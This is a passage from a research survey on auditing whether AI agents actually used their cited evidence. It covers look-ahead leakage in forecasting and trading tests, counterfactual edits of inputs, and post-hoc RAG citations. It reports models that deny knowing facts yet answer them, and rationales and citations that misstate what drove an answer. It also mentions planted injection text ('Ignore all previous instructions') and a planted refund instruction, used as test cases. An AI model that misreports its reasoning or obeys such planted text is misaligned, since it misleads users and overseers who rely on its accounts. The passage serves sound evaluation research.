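Source precision is the share of the sources an agent cited or opened that appear in a set of articles, compiled once the outcome was known, about the events that led to it. If an agent cites five articles and three of them are in the set, it scores 60%. The score measures whether the sources are relevant, not whether they influenced the agent's answer. An agent could open the same five articles, ignore them all, answer from memory and still score 60%. In the search condition, source precision was almost the same for correct forecasts (63.7%) as for wrong ones (61.5%).

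The gateway relies on accurate timestamps, and because it works in whole days, it can miss leaks within a day. It also can't block what a model memorized in training. Without search, GPT-5.4 answered 69.2% of the questions correctly, but only 52.7% of those left after Chi and colleagues removed the ones that opened before the model's cutoff. Memory is the likely reason for the drop, though the removed questions may also have been easier.

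### Telling a model to forget

The easiest way to deal with a model's memory of later events is to tell it to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this on 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. Of these, 201 resolved before the earliest knowledge cutoff among nine models, so every model might have learned the answers in training. The other 276 resolved after the latest cutoff.

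The models answered with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, and with and without writing a chain of thought first. Each model answered each question three times under each condition, and the researchers averaged its forecasts.

Without the instruction, the models did much better on the early questions than on the late ones, as expected if they remembered the answers. The instruction closed only 48% of this gap in Brier scores, whereas it should have closed all of it if the models could ignore those memories. The remaining 52% is the share of the advantage that persisted, not the share of forecasts that leaked. The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because training data contain so much about elections and wars.

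Once the models had the instruction, asking for a chain of thought made little further difference. An automated audit of the resulting reasoning on early questions found no forbidden later information in 98.8% of the texts from three models trained specifically to reason, and in 98.2% of those from the other six. Human annotators checked 36 texts and agreed with the audit 94% of the time. Yet the reasoning models scored 0.097 better on early questions than on late ones, and the other models 0.067 better.

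One question was whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that such ceasefires were relatively rare and started from a rough estimate of 10–20%. Its final forecast was 4%, and there was no ceasefire. Memory of the outcome may have lowered the forecast, but a careful forecaster in 2022 could have given the same answer, so the leak can be detected only from scores across many questions.

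*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes a more detailed audit. The audit splits a rationale into claims, dates each one, and weights those that came too late by their effect on the prediction. This could catch a leaked fact that appears in the rationale, but not one that influences the forecast without being stated.

### Were the later questions harder?

Human forecasters on Metaculus found the early and late questions about equally difficult. In the first two weeks of each question, their Brier score was 0.232 on the early questions and 0.243 on the late ones. A difference in difficulty therefore probably doesn't explain why the models did worse on the late questions.

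The human scores don't settle the matter, because the instruction gave the models a handicap that the humans didn't have. It set the same date for every question, so a model that followed it would have been forecasting at most about 15 months ahead on the early questions and more than two years ahead on the late ones. Even a model with no memory of the answers might have done worse on the late questions for that reason.

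Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem. Questions from the last three months of 2024 fell after GPT-5.1's stated cutoff of September 2024 but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. On these questions, DeepSeek had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had 0.204, where lower is better. On questions after both cutoffs, DeepSeek scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21, so DeepSeek was not a better forecaster in general. Each model's scores worsened sharply around its own stated cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek. If the questions had suddenly become harder, both models should have got worse at the same time.

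This argument depends on the stated cutoffs, and *Simulated Ignorance Fails* gives DeepSeek's as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a test of financial facts to estimate that DeepSeek-V3.2's knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, and got the same result for GPT-5, the predecessor of GPT-5.1. If the same were true of world events, DeepSeek's advantage on the late-2024 questions would need another explanation.

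But a model may well retain information about a war or an election for longer than information about monthly prices, and DeepSeek's scores did not jump until January 2025. Leakage is still the best explanation for most of the gap. The 52% figure is less certain because it comes from comparing different questions with different time horizons.

Qian and colleagues also found that a model's account of what it remembers is unreliable. They asked models about 2,226 dated US facts, such as inflation rates and share prices, and counted the first published value as correct. They measured knowledge on 1,340 of these, leaving out numbers that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. GPT-5 chose the correct answer 76% of the time, compared with about 27% for guessing. It claimed to know only 38% of the full set, yet it answered correctly on 61% of the facts it said it did not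 know.

When the researchers told GPT-5 to answer as if it were an earlier date, the share of answers in which it claimed prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. In one case it said it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then chose the correct price, $55.51, from four options. A reviewer who believed the denial would have counted this as an impressive forecast.

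### Memory in trading tests

A date in the prompt can be enough to change a model's judgment. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave 15 models monthly snapshots of the US economy and asked each for trading hypotheses. The snapshots contained only figures published by that month, which excluded later revisions. The prompts gave either the true date, no date, or a false date 66 months away from the true one.

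Jia measured how much more often the models made pessimistic calls in 11 crisis months, such as those in late 2008, than in calm ones. Adding the date to an otherwise undated snapshot widened this difference in all six models from 2026. False dates had a similar effect. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference was 49.5 percentage points larger when Jia sorted the months by their false dates than by their true ones. The model became pessimistic when the data was labeled 2008, even if the figures came from a calm year.

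This is strong evidence that the date affected the calls. It doesn't show that the models remembered particular market movements, since knowing that 2008 was a crisis year would be enough to change their calls. Memory also doesn't always affect a model's judgment. Llama 3.1 70B could recall how the market had moved in past months, but adding a date had no clear effect on its calls.

Jia also estimated when each model's recall of outcomes ended. Of the seven models with a usable estimate and an official cutoff, five stopped three to eight months before the official date, one in the stated month, and one a month later. Official cutoffs are therefore usually safe to use, but a careful test should leave a margin after them.

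Another approach is to compare trading results before and after the cutoff. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading agents on GPT-4o, whose cutoff was October 2023. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 shares in the middle half of 2021 and the second half of 2024, when the market rose by similar amounts (13.79% and 13.35%). The agents' Sharpe ratios, which measure return above the risk-free rate relative to its variability, were 51% to 62% lower in the second period.

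The drop is consistent with the agents having benefited from memory, but two periods with similar returns can differ in many other ways. Trading results are also noisy. Wang found that two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tests for leakage by checking whether forecasts predict returns better in cases where the model probably saw the outcome in training. This test does not rely on comparing two periods. Ren and colleagues report that forecasts did predict returns better in those cases, and that the pattern disappeared after the training cutoff.

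A model may remember an outcome without using the memory, so showing that it remembers establishes only that a leak was possible. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without showing it any data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements, against 0.25 for periods after its cutoff. But when Wang gave it market data and asked for forecasts, its forecasts were no better with the companies' real names than with aliases, so there was no sign that its memory of 2022 helped.

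### Live testing, dated training and anonymized inputs

Researchers have three main ways to keep a model's memory out of a test, and each gives something up:

| Remedy | Can it cover past years? | Does it exclude memory of the outcome? | Does it test the agent's own model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live testing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dated training | Yes | Yes, if the training text has correct dates | No |
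| Anonymized inputs | Yes | No, since the model may recognize the case | Yes |

In a live test, the agent acts before the outcome exists, so nothing can leak. But results come slowly, and Wang points out that a model released next year can never trade the days on which today's leaderboards are based. A quicker compromise is to use past events from after the model's cutoff. The newest models have the fewest such events, however, and comparing several models requires events from after all of their cutoffs.

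Dated training keeps text written after a cutoff date out of a model's training data. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) starts with an early model and continues its training one year at a time, keeping a separate version for each year. *SciTBERT* (2026) trains a new model from scratch for each year. It dates each document by the latest time someone could have written it. It also rebuilds the list of word fragments that the model uses, because a list made in 2021 might include "covid" and leak a small amount of later information into a 2018 model.

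Training a model only on text from before a cutoff date fails if the documents have wrong dates, as *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) acknowledges. The paper checks for leaks by asking its models to name the winners of US presidential elections. The version trained on text up to 1999 named Bill Clinton for 1992 and got all five later elections wrong. This test would expose a large leak, but it could easily miss a few misdated documents about share prices.

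These models are also much weaker than the ones people use. Ren and colleagues report that a trading strategy based on the instruction-tuned version had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, against 1.53 and 1.76 for two models without date limits. Leakage probably explains some of that difference, and lower ability may explain some. The 11 dated models that Qian and colleagues tested had close to chance accuracy even on facts from before their cutoffs. A dated model can help show whether old news could have predicted returns, but not what a different model remembered when it made a trade.

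Anonymizing the inputs lets a researcher test the agent's own model on past years. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) had GPT-3.5 judge whether headlines were good or bad for a company's share price. They then replaced company and product names with "Blahblahblah" and asked again. If the model had been using its memory of later returns, trading on its judgments should have earned less once the names were gone.

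Within the training period, trading on the anonymized headlines earned more than trading on the originals. Average daily returns rose from 25.08 to 30.97 basis points on one set of headlines (p = 0.066) and from 10.74 to 13.84 on another (p = 0.017). Glasserman and Lin concluded that general knowledge about the companies distracted the model, and that this hurt performance more than memory of later returns helped. For example, GPT-3.5 rated a headline about Pfizer buying Allergan as bad for Allergan. With the name removed, it rated the news as good, and the shares did rise by 6%. The original rating may have been negative because the model's training data covered the deal's collapse six months later.

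The result doesn't rule out look-ahead leakage, because anonymization removes two influences at once and the experiment measures only their combined effect. After the training period, trading on the anonymized headlines earned less on the first set and more on the second, but neither difference was statistically significant at the 5% level.

A model may still work out names that have been hidden. One of the altered headlines still mentioned the video game *Halo Infinite*, from which almost any model could identify Microsoft. Ren and colleagues describe a study in which models reconstructed hidden company names and dates from small clues. Removing more clues would make this harder, but it would also remove information that a trader at the time could legitimately have used.

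## Testing use by removing or changing the evidence

Even if an agent received a document before making a decision, a reviewer has to change the document and rerun the decision to find out whether it affected the outcome.

This approach follows David Lewis's philosophical account of causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) quotes him: "We think of a cause as something that makes a difference". Lewis meant a difference from what would have happened without the cause. He later allowed for chance, so that one event depends on another if it would have been much less likely without the other. If someone turns up a dial that makes a bomb more likely to explode, and the bomb explodes, turning the dial was a cause even though the bomb might have exploded anyway. Likewise, a reviewer testing a trading agent should look for a change in how often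 it buys when the evidence is removed or changed.

### Measuring the effect of one input

To measure causal use, the reviewer reruns the same decision n times with the evidence and n times without it, then subtracts one average from the other:

effect = (1/n) × Σ yᵢ(with) − (1/n) × Σ yᵢ(without)

For a trade, y is 1 if the agent buys and 0 if it does not. For a forecast, y is the probability the agent gives. Suppose the agent in the invented trade buys in 18 of 20 runs with the company filing and in 11 of 20 without it. The effect is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35. This estimate is rough because there are so few runs, and its 95% interval is about 0.10 to 0.60.

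The result shows how the agent tends to act in this situation, but leaves some doubt about the one purchase under review. If the two rates were exact, the agent would buy in 90 of 100 runs with the filing and 55 of 100 without it, so at least 35 of the 90 purchases would depend on the filing. At most 45 would, because the agent doesn't buy in only 45 of the runs without it. The filing would therefore be necessary for between 39% and 50% of the purchases, and fresh reruns can't show whether the one at 10:02 was among them.

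### Four kinds of edit

Reviewers can change the evidence in several ways, and each gives different information.

| Edit | In the invented trade | What the reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Remove the filing | Whether the agent needed the filing, given everything else it had |
| Substitution | Change "profits rose 12%" to "profits fell 12%" | Whether the decision follows the profit figure |
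| Contradiction | Keep the filing and add a report that disputes its profit figure | Which source the agent follows when two conflict |
| Insertion | Give the filing to an agent that has no other documents about the company | Whether the filing is enough to change the decision |

*CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) compared three ways of editing the evidence for 200 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The model, Qwen-3 8B, received five passages per question, and one of them, usually a passage the model reported using, was then deleted, replaced or duplicated. The model answered 58.5% of the questions correctly with the original passages, 28.5% after the deletion, 27.0% after replacement with a related but unhelpful passage, and 58.5% after duplication. In a separate run without any passages, it answered 22% correctly, so deleting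 one well-chosen passage removed most of the benefit of having all five.

Deletion and substitution had similar effects there, but their effects can differ greatly. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) changed only what a search agent's searches returned. On HotpotQA, the agent scored 44.8 out of 100 with real pages, 22.3 when searches returned no evidence, and 4.7 when they kept returning the wrong pages. Compared with no evidence, real pages added 22.5 points and wrong pages removed 17.6. A reviewer who compared only real pages with wrong ones would find a gap of 40.1 points, which combines both effects.

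In another version of the experiment, an early search returned misleading evidence but later searches could return real pages. The score recovered to 39.1. An agent that can keep searching may therefore recover from a change to one document, which makes that document look unimportant.

The reviewer should make the edit at the point where the evidence first reached the agent, then let the agent redo everything after it. If the agent wrote itself a note at 09:59 saying that profits were up 12%, deleting only the filing would leave the figure in the context. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that reruns all the later steps after replacing a tool result, editing the earlier messages, forcing a different action, switching to another model, or having the agent make the same decision again. *Project Ariadne* (2026) applies the same method to an agent's reasoning, replacing one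 step with a thought that contradicts it.

### The noise floor and the unedited control

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured the noise floor of a simulated clinical agent, which is how often its actions differ between runs on the same case. They ran each of 16 invented patient cases ten times and compared every pair of runs on six yes-or-no actions. The agent's action differed in 8.7% of the 4,320 comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution about a controlled drug, an action for which the agent had no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

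Developers can reduce this variation by setting a model's temperature to zero, which makes it pick the most likely next piece of text. At that setting, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own hardware gave the same result in all five runs, but the results from a model hosted by an outside provider still varied. The reviewer therefore needs to measure the noise floor on the same configuration that made the decision.

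It is tempting to compare the noise floor with how often an edited run disagrees with an unedited one, but this comparison can hide a real effect. If an agent takes an action with probability p, two identical runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). If an edit changes the probability from p₀ to p₁, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the chance of disagreement between an unedited and an edited run is:

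disagreement = ½ × [2p₀(1 − p₀) + 2p₁(1 − p₁)] + (p₁ − p₀)²

Squaring the effect makes a small one very hard to detect. Suppose that deleting a profit warning raises the agent's chance of buying from 50% to 60%. Two unedited runs disagree half the time, and so do an unedited run and an edited one. The reviewer can detect the effect only by checking which run buys when an edited and an unedited run disagree. Only the edited run buys in 30% of pairs, and only the unedited run buys in 20%. This method can still miss effects that push some decisions one way and others the opposite way if the reviewer pools those decisions.

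The reviewer also has to compare edited reruns with unedited reruns, not with the original decision. Suppose an agent buys in 60% of runs, and a reviewer picks one of its purchases to test. Even if the reviewer changes nothing, about 40% of the reruns will end without a purchase. The provider may also have updated the model since the original decision, which could shift the results. More reruns don't solve this problem because, as *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) points out, averaging can't generally remove a systematic shift. Comparing with unedited reruns helps because the shift affects both sets.

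Both sets should restart from the same step. Shah gives the example of a customer-service agent that receives a message containing a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Restarting from the lookup may prevent the refund simply because the agent makes the refund decision again. If an unedited control also restarts from the lookup, the agent repeats that decision in both sets, so the effect of repeating it can't be mistaken for an effect of the edit.

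A reviewer can also make an edit that should not matter, such as deleting an irrelevant document of the same length as the filing. If that edit stops the purchase as often as deleting the filing does, the agent is probably reacting to the disruption rather than to the loss of the filing.

### Two articles that report the same fact

Suppose an agent forecasts whether a central bank will cut interest rates next month. Its context includes two articles, A and B, which both report that inflation has fallen sharply. A reviewer reruns the forecast many times with each combination of articles and gets these averages:

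| Articles in the context | Average forecast |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.40 |
| Only A | 0.70 |
| Only B | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.72 |

Removing both articles lowers the forecast by 0.32, but removing either one alone lowers it by only 0.02. The agent therefore relied heavily on the fall in inflation and could learn of it from either article. A reviewer who removed only one article at a time could wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

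The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides a joint effect among the things that produced it. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies it to documents by averaging what each document adds over every order in which they could be added. Here there are only two orders. If A comes first, it raises the forecast from 0.40 to 0.70. If it comes second, it raises the forecast from 0.70 to 0.72:

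φ(A) = ½ × (0.70 − 0.40) + ½ × (0.72 − 0.70) = 0.16

Article B also gets 0.16, and the two shares add up to the full 0.32. Removing one article changes the forecast by 0.02 if the other stays and by 0.30 if the other is already gone, so neither share measures the effect of removing an article. The shares also depend on the number of copies. If a third article repeated the fact and the forecast stayed at 0.72, each share would drop to about 0.11, though the agent would rely on the fact as much as before. To find out whether the fall in inflation mattered, the reviewer should remove every document that reports it.

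Testing one document at a time causes the opposite error when the evidence works only in combination. Suppose the forecast stayed at 0.40 with either article alone and rose to 0.72 with both. Removing either article would then lower it by 0.32, so the two effects would add up to 0.64, twice the true total. Each article's Shapley value would again be 0.16, the same as when the articles duplicate each other, so the reviewer needs the full table to tell the two cases apart.

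Jain and Vedam found both kinds of dependence in a test of 51 questions with two supporting passages each. On a scale from 0 to 1, removing one passage lowered the average score by 0.205 or 0.186, depending on which was removed, and removing both lowered it by 0.493. However, removing both did more damage than the worse single removal in only ten of the 51 cases. In seven, the model's answer survived the loss of either passage but not of both. Jain and Vedam call those passages complementary, but this result suggests that they were redundant and that the model's parametric memory may also have helped.

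Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten documents have 1,024 combinations and each needs repeated runs. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early shortcut. The method splits the context into sources, usually sentences, removes random sets of them, and measures how likely the model is to produce its original response with each set removed. It then fits a formula that predicts this likelihood by adding up the weights of the remaining sentences, with most weights set to zero. Each sentence's weight is its score. In one example, the method needed only 32 random removals for a context of 98 sentences.

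ContextCite measures how much a sentence affected the model's answer, not whether it supports that answer, so it can give a high score to a sentence that the model misread. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it on question answering and news summaries with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, which included removing each sentence separately and using the network's attention weights.

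Adding up weights works badly when sources are redundant. A simplified version of the method, fitted directly to the four average forecasts, would give each article a weight of 0.16 and predict 0.47 with neither article and 0.79 with both. The true averages are 0.40 and 0.72. ContextCite also scores one fixed response to one fixed context, whereas an agent that is missing a document may search for another.

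### When the decision does not change

In the invented trade, the reviewer removed the filing and the agent still bought. It seems natural to conclude that the agent had not used the filing. But the conclusion follows only if four other things are true:

1. The edit removed the information, and no other copy of it reached the agent.
2. Nothing else took the filing's place once it was gone.
3. The reruns were numerous and sensitive enough to reveal a change.
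4. The agent treated the edited input as it would have treated a natural one.

Each of these tests can fail, and the most familiar reason is redundancy. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl describe two arsonists who drop matches in a dry forest, where either match would be enough to burn it down. Removing only one match would not have prevented the fire, but it would be odd to say that neither caused it. Halpern and Pearl instead ask whether the fire depends on one match when the other was never lit, provided that this change does not interfere with how the first match causes the fire. A reviewer can likewise remove article B and then test article A, which changes the forecast from 0.70 to 0.40.

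Halpern later proposed a stricter definition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), under which many things we ordinarily call causes are only parts of causes. The cause of the fire is then both matches together. He writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any such definition is right. A reviewer can avoid choosing a definition by reporting what happened when each article was removed alone and when both were removed.

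Redundant causes can also share responsibility. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, point out that each person who votes for the winner is less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 one. Similarly, an article is less responsible for a forecast if it was one of eleven reporting the same fact than if it was the only source.

The reviewer can't delete a fact that the model memorized in training. Evidence from after the knowledge cutoff makes a cleaner test because the model is unlikely to have memorized it.

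#### Backup causes

Lewis discusses a case in which two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second doesn't fire because he sees her pull the trigger. If the first had not taken aim, the second would have fired and the dictator would still have died, but the first assassin is still the cause of his death. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) notes that any test that changes one possible cause at a time fails when there are backup causes, like the second assassin, or redundant ones.

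Lewis solved this by tracing the events in between. Once the first assassin's bullet was in the air, the second assassin had already held back, so the death depended on that bullet. The bullet, in turn, depended on the first assassin having taken aim. A reviewer can do something similar with an agent's log. If the agent can't open the filing, it may run another search, find a news summary with the same profit figures and buy the share because of the summary. The log of the edited run would show the extra search, and the reviewer could then block it and test the filing again.

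*Learning to Seek Evidence* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows how a backup can replace evidence that researchers remove. The paper describes an agent that estimates whether a chest X-ray shows a given condition. The agent can call a tool that picks out a region of the image and returns a score. To test the tool, the researchers masked the region it had chosen and ran it again. The score fell by 0.000 because the tool moved to the next most promising region, which gave it nearly the same score.

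Huang and colleagues then tested the agent's decision instead of the tool's score. They masked the region the agent had used in 77 cases where it had adopted evidence. The agent's Brier score worsened from 0.441 to 0.470. They concluded that the evidence was "causally integral" to the agent's decisions.

Testing the decision was the right idea, but this result only weakly supports the paper's conclusion. The paper gives no margin of error for the 0.029 and no comparison with masking a random region. That comparison matters because, in the test of the tool alone, masking random regions lowered the score by 0.084, compared with 0.133 for regions marked by human annotators. The paper also describes the evidence source in this version of the agent as non-visual, so it is unclear how hiding part of the image affected the decision.

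#### Too few runs, or an odd input

Random variation can hide a real effect as well as produce a false one. For an agent that buys 90% of the time, a comparison of 20 edited runs with 20 unedited ones has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. The reviewer would need nearly 700 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%. The agent's confidence can also fall without changing its yes-or-no decision. Asking the agent for its probability of buying in every run would reveal the change, though the request might alter how it decides.

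Edits can also produce inputs that an agent would not normally see. Deleting a filing may leave behind an empty tool result, or a later email that refers to "the attached figures". These oddities may make the agent act differently than it would have if the filing had never existed. In one of Jain and Vedam's examples, the model correctly gave the population of a county in Kansas as 9,984, then answered "Unknown" when they deleted the passage about the county. They had told it to use only the passages provided, so the answer partly reflects that instruction. Without it, the model might have tried to answer from memory.

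The choice of replacement can matter too, though it made little difference in Jain and Vedam's test. They replaced passages with random passages, passages similar to the question, or passages similar to the original. The model answered 35.4% of questions correctly in all three cases.

The agent may also notice the edit. If the reviewer changes "profits rose 12%" to "profits fell 12%" but leaves the profit table alone, the agent may trust the table and buy as before. In that case it rejected the edit, and it may have relied on the real profit figure all along. *RFEval* (2026), which plants flawed reasoning in a model's input, separates models that openly correct the flaw from those that correct it silently. The reviewer can easily find open corrections in the agent's text, but after a silent correction the result looks the same as if the evidence had no effect. The reviewer can make an edit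 harder to notice by changing every related figure, or by substituting a real filing from a quarter when profits fell.

If the agent still buys without the filing, the reviewer can conclude only that removing it, with everything else in place, changed the chance of buying by no more than the margin of error. That finding would still be hard to reconcile with a rationale that presents the filing as decisive.

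### When the decision does change

If removing the filing reliably stops the purchase, the filing influenced the decision. But the rationale may still be wrong about how. The agent may cite the rise in profits when it was responding to a share buyback announced on the next page. Or the company's name in the filing may have led the agent to draw on favourable articles from its training data.

To test whether profits drove the purchase, as the agent claims, the reviewer should predict the result and then change only the profits and any figures that depend on them. If the claim is true, the agent should buy less often when profits fall, and a larger fall should usually have a larger effect. Changing the name of the company's auditor should make little difference. A rationale that passes these tests is much more credible than one for which the reviewer has shown only that the agent needed the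 cited document.

Text can also influence an agent's response without being evidence that the response is true. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted malicious instructions, such as "Ignore all previous instructions", in the context and used ContextCite to find which text had produced the response. ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score in more than 95% of cases.

In Jain and Vedam's experiment, adding a second copy of a passage gave Qwen no new information but changed which passages it reported using. Its share of correct answers stayed the same. In one case, Qwen gave the same correct answer, but its stated confidence fell from 0.9 to 0.5. A reviewer who saw only the change in confidence might think the model had learned something from the second copy.

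A change in the rationale is weaker evidence of use than a change in the decision. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), about sorting money-laundering alerts, reports a faithfulness score of 0.76 for its method when evidence is removed, against 0.57 for a system that only retrieves documents. The paper interprets this as the model updating its rationale and citations more consistently when an important item is missing. That is an improvement, but a model can stop citing a document just because it is no longer there. If the model gives a new reason for the same decision, the original reason may have been a post-hoc rationalization.

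### Rerunning the model to check its explanation

Some researchers build these tests into writing the explanation itself. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, used a language model to explain the actions of a separate model that plays the survival game Crafter. The language model drafts an explanation, splits it into testable claims, and tests them by editing the game state and observing what the playing model does. To test the claim that the playing model made a stone pickaxe to gather iron, for example, the language model can remove the iron and check whether the playing model still makes the pickaxe. It marks each claim as corroborated, refuted or inconclusive, then rewrites the explanation to match.

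To score an explanation, an evaluator used it to predict what the player would do in five edited states, and the researchers then ran the player to check the predictions. Across 41 scenarios, 46% of predictions were correct with the new method, compared with 20% for the best alternative. When the language model only reflected on its draft, without testing the claims, the score was 18%, about the same as leaving the draft unchanged. This is good evidence that the improvement came from rerunning the player and not from rewriting the text.

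The testing increased the text processed per question from about 14,900 tokens to 38,700. More than half of the predictions were still wrong, though the evaluator also made some mistakes. The method also counts a claim as refuted if removing the supposed reason leaves the action unchanged. If the player wanted the pickaxe to gather both iron and stone, removing either reason might not change the action, so the system could delete two true claims. Kim and colleagues could reduce this error by also testing reasons in pairs, but that would require even more runs.

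## Citations chosen after the answer

Many AI systems that look things up put a citation after each claim. The model may generate an answer without using a source, then attach one that agrees with it, which is a form of post-hoc rationalization. This is hard to spot because the answer can look correct and the cited source can contain the claim, so a reader who checks the source will usually assume the model got the claim from there.

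*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, by Jonas Wallat, Maria Heuss and colleagues, illustrates the problem through a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with the help of retrieved documents.) One document in the model's context gives Berlin as the capital, and another praises the city's nightlife. Citing the nightlife document would be incorrect because it doesn't support the answer. Citing the first document would be correct, but it would be faithful only if that document influenced the answer.

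Under the paper's definition, a citation is faithful only if the source was available to the model, supports the claim and was causally used in producing it. Some systems write the answer before searching for sources, so their citations can't be faithful. It is uncertain whether citations are faithful when a model already has the documents and writes the answer and citations together.

### Pasting the answer's words into another passage

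Wallat and colleagues devised a test for these cases. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer had trained to answer with citations. The model first answered real users' questions from five retrieved documents. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. The added phrase alone gave the model no good reason to cite that document.

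The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random document, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. These figures cover only the cases in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer. Wallat and colleagues suggested that the model was sometimes answering from memory and then finding a source by matching words.

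Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. The model answered about 500 questions from each of four datasets, using five passages and ending every sentence with exactly one citation. Khan and Bhuyan copied four consecutive words from a cited sentence, pasted them at the end of a retrieved passage that the sentence had not cited, and reran the model. They then found the sentence in the new answer that best matched the original and checked whether it cited the altered passage.

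In one case, the question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the article about Ledger was still in its context.

To find out how often the added words caused the citation, Khan and Bhuyan subtracted the rate at which the model cited the same passage without them:

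attributable rate = P(cites passage | words added) − P(cites passage | no words added)

The attributable rate was 14.0% on Natural Questions (52 of 371 claims), 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The first three datasets use Wikipedia passages and RAGTruth uses other web text, but Khan and Bhuyan could not tell why RAGTruth's rate was so much lower.

They did not need extra runs to measure the control for these figures. Removing the four words restores the original context exactly, and the model always picked the most likely next token, so it would have repeated its original answer. That answer did not cite the passage for the claim, so the control rate is zero. This shortcut would not work for every model. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, found that when GPT-5.4 regenerated an answer from identical inputs, 15% of its decisions about whether to cite a particular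 source changed.

The control makes a large difference when the model has already cited the altered passage for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan found that the model cited such passages somewhere in its new answer in 79% to 90% of cases. Without the added words the rate was 100%, because they had picked passages that the model was already citing. The attributable rate was therefore negative, between −10 and −21 percentage points. When they counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, it was between 11 and 20 points.

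Wallat and colleagues had no such control for their 55% figure. They required the phrase to reappear in the new answer, but Khan and Bhuyan's four words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when Khan and Bhuyan had added nothing. The two experiments also used different models and citation formats, so the lower rates in the later one don't show that citation has improved.

Khan and Bhuyan take their results to mean that about one citation in seven is unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions, but their test doesn't quite establish that. As they acknowledge, the added words are in the altered passage, so a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages. The passage may also have supported the claim before the edit, since all five passages came from the same document for 37% of the Natural Questions items. When Khan and Bhuyan instead pasted the words into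 a passage from an unrelated question, the rates fell to 10.8, 4.4, 7.6 and 2.1 points.

A citation that moves could also have been faithful before it moved. The model may have learned Ledger's name from the article and been misled only when the cartoon passage also contained it. Conversely, a model that always answers from memory and then cites the best matching source would pass the test. The attributable rate is good evidence that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but it doesn't measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

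### Training on correct answers

Developers train some search agents by rewarding them when their final answer matches a known correct one. Khan and Bhuyan tested three such agents, all trained from the same Qwen model. The table gives the share of claims for which each model's citation moved to the altered passage.

| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
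| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents did significantly better than the original model on any dataset. R-Search did worse on all four, though only the difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant. The experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a change of seven percentage points, so it could easily have missed a smaller improvement.

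The lack of improvement isn't surprising, since an agent earns the same reward for a correct answer whichever passage it cites. But Khan and Bhuyan did not let the agents search, as the agents had been trained to do. The agents had to answer in one step from five fixed passages, in an unfamiliar format, and Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions. The agents might cite differently when they choose their own sources.

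Khan and Bhuyan propose using the test in training by penalizing a model whenever its citation follows the pasted words. This would probably teach the model to ignore stray phrases, but the model could still answer from memory and cite whichever passage agreed with its answer.

### Changing a value in every passage

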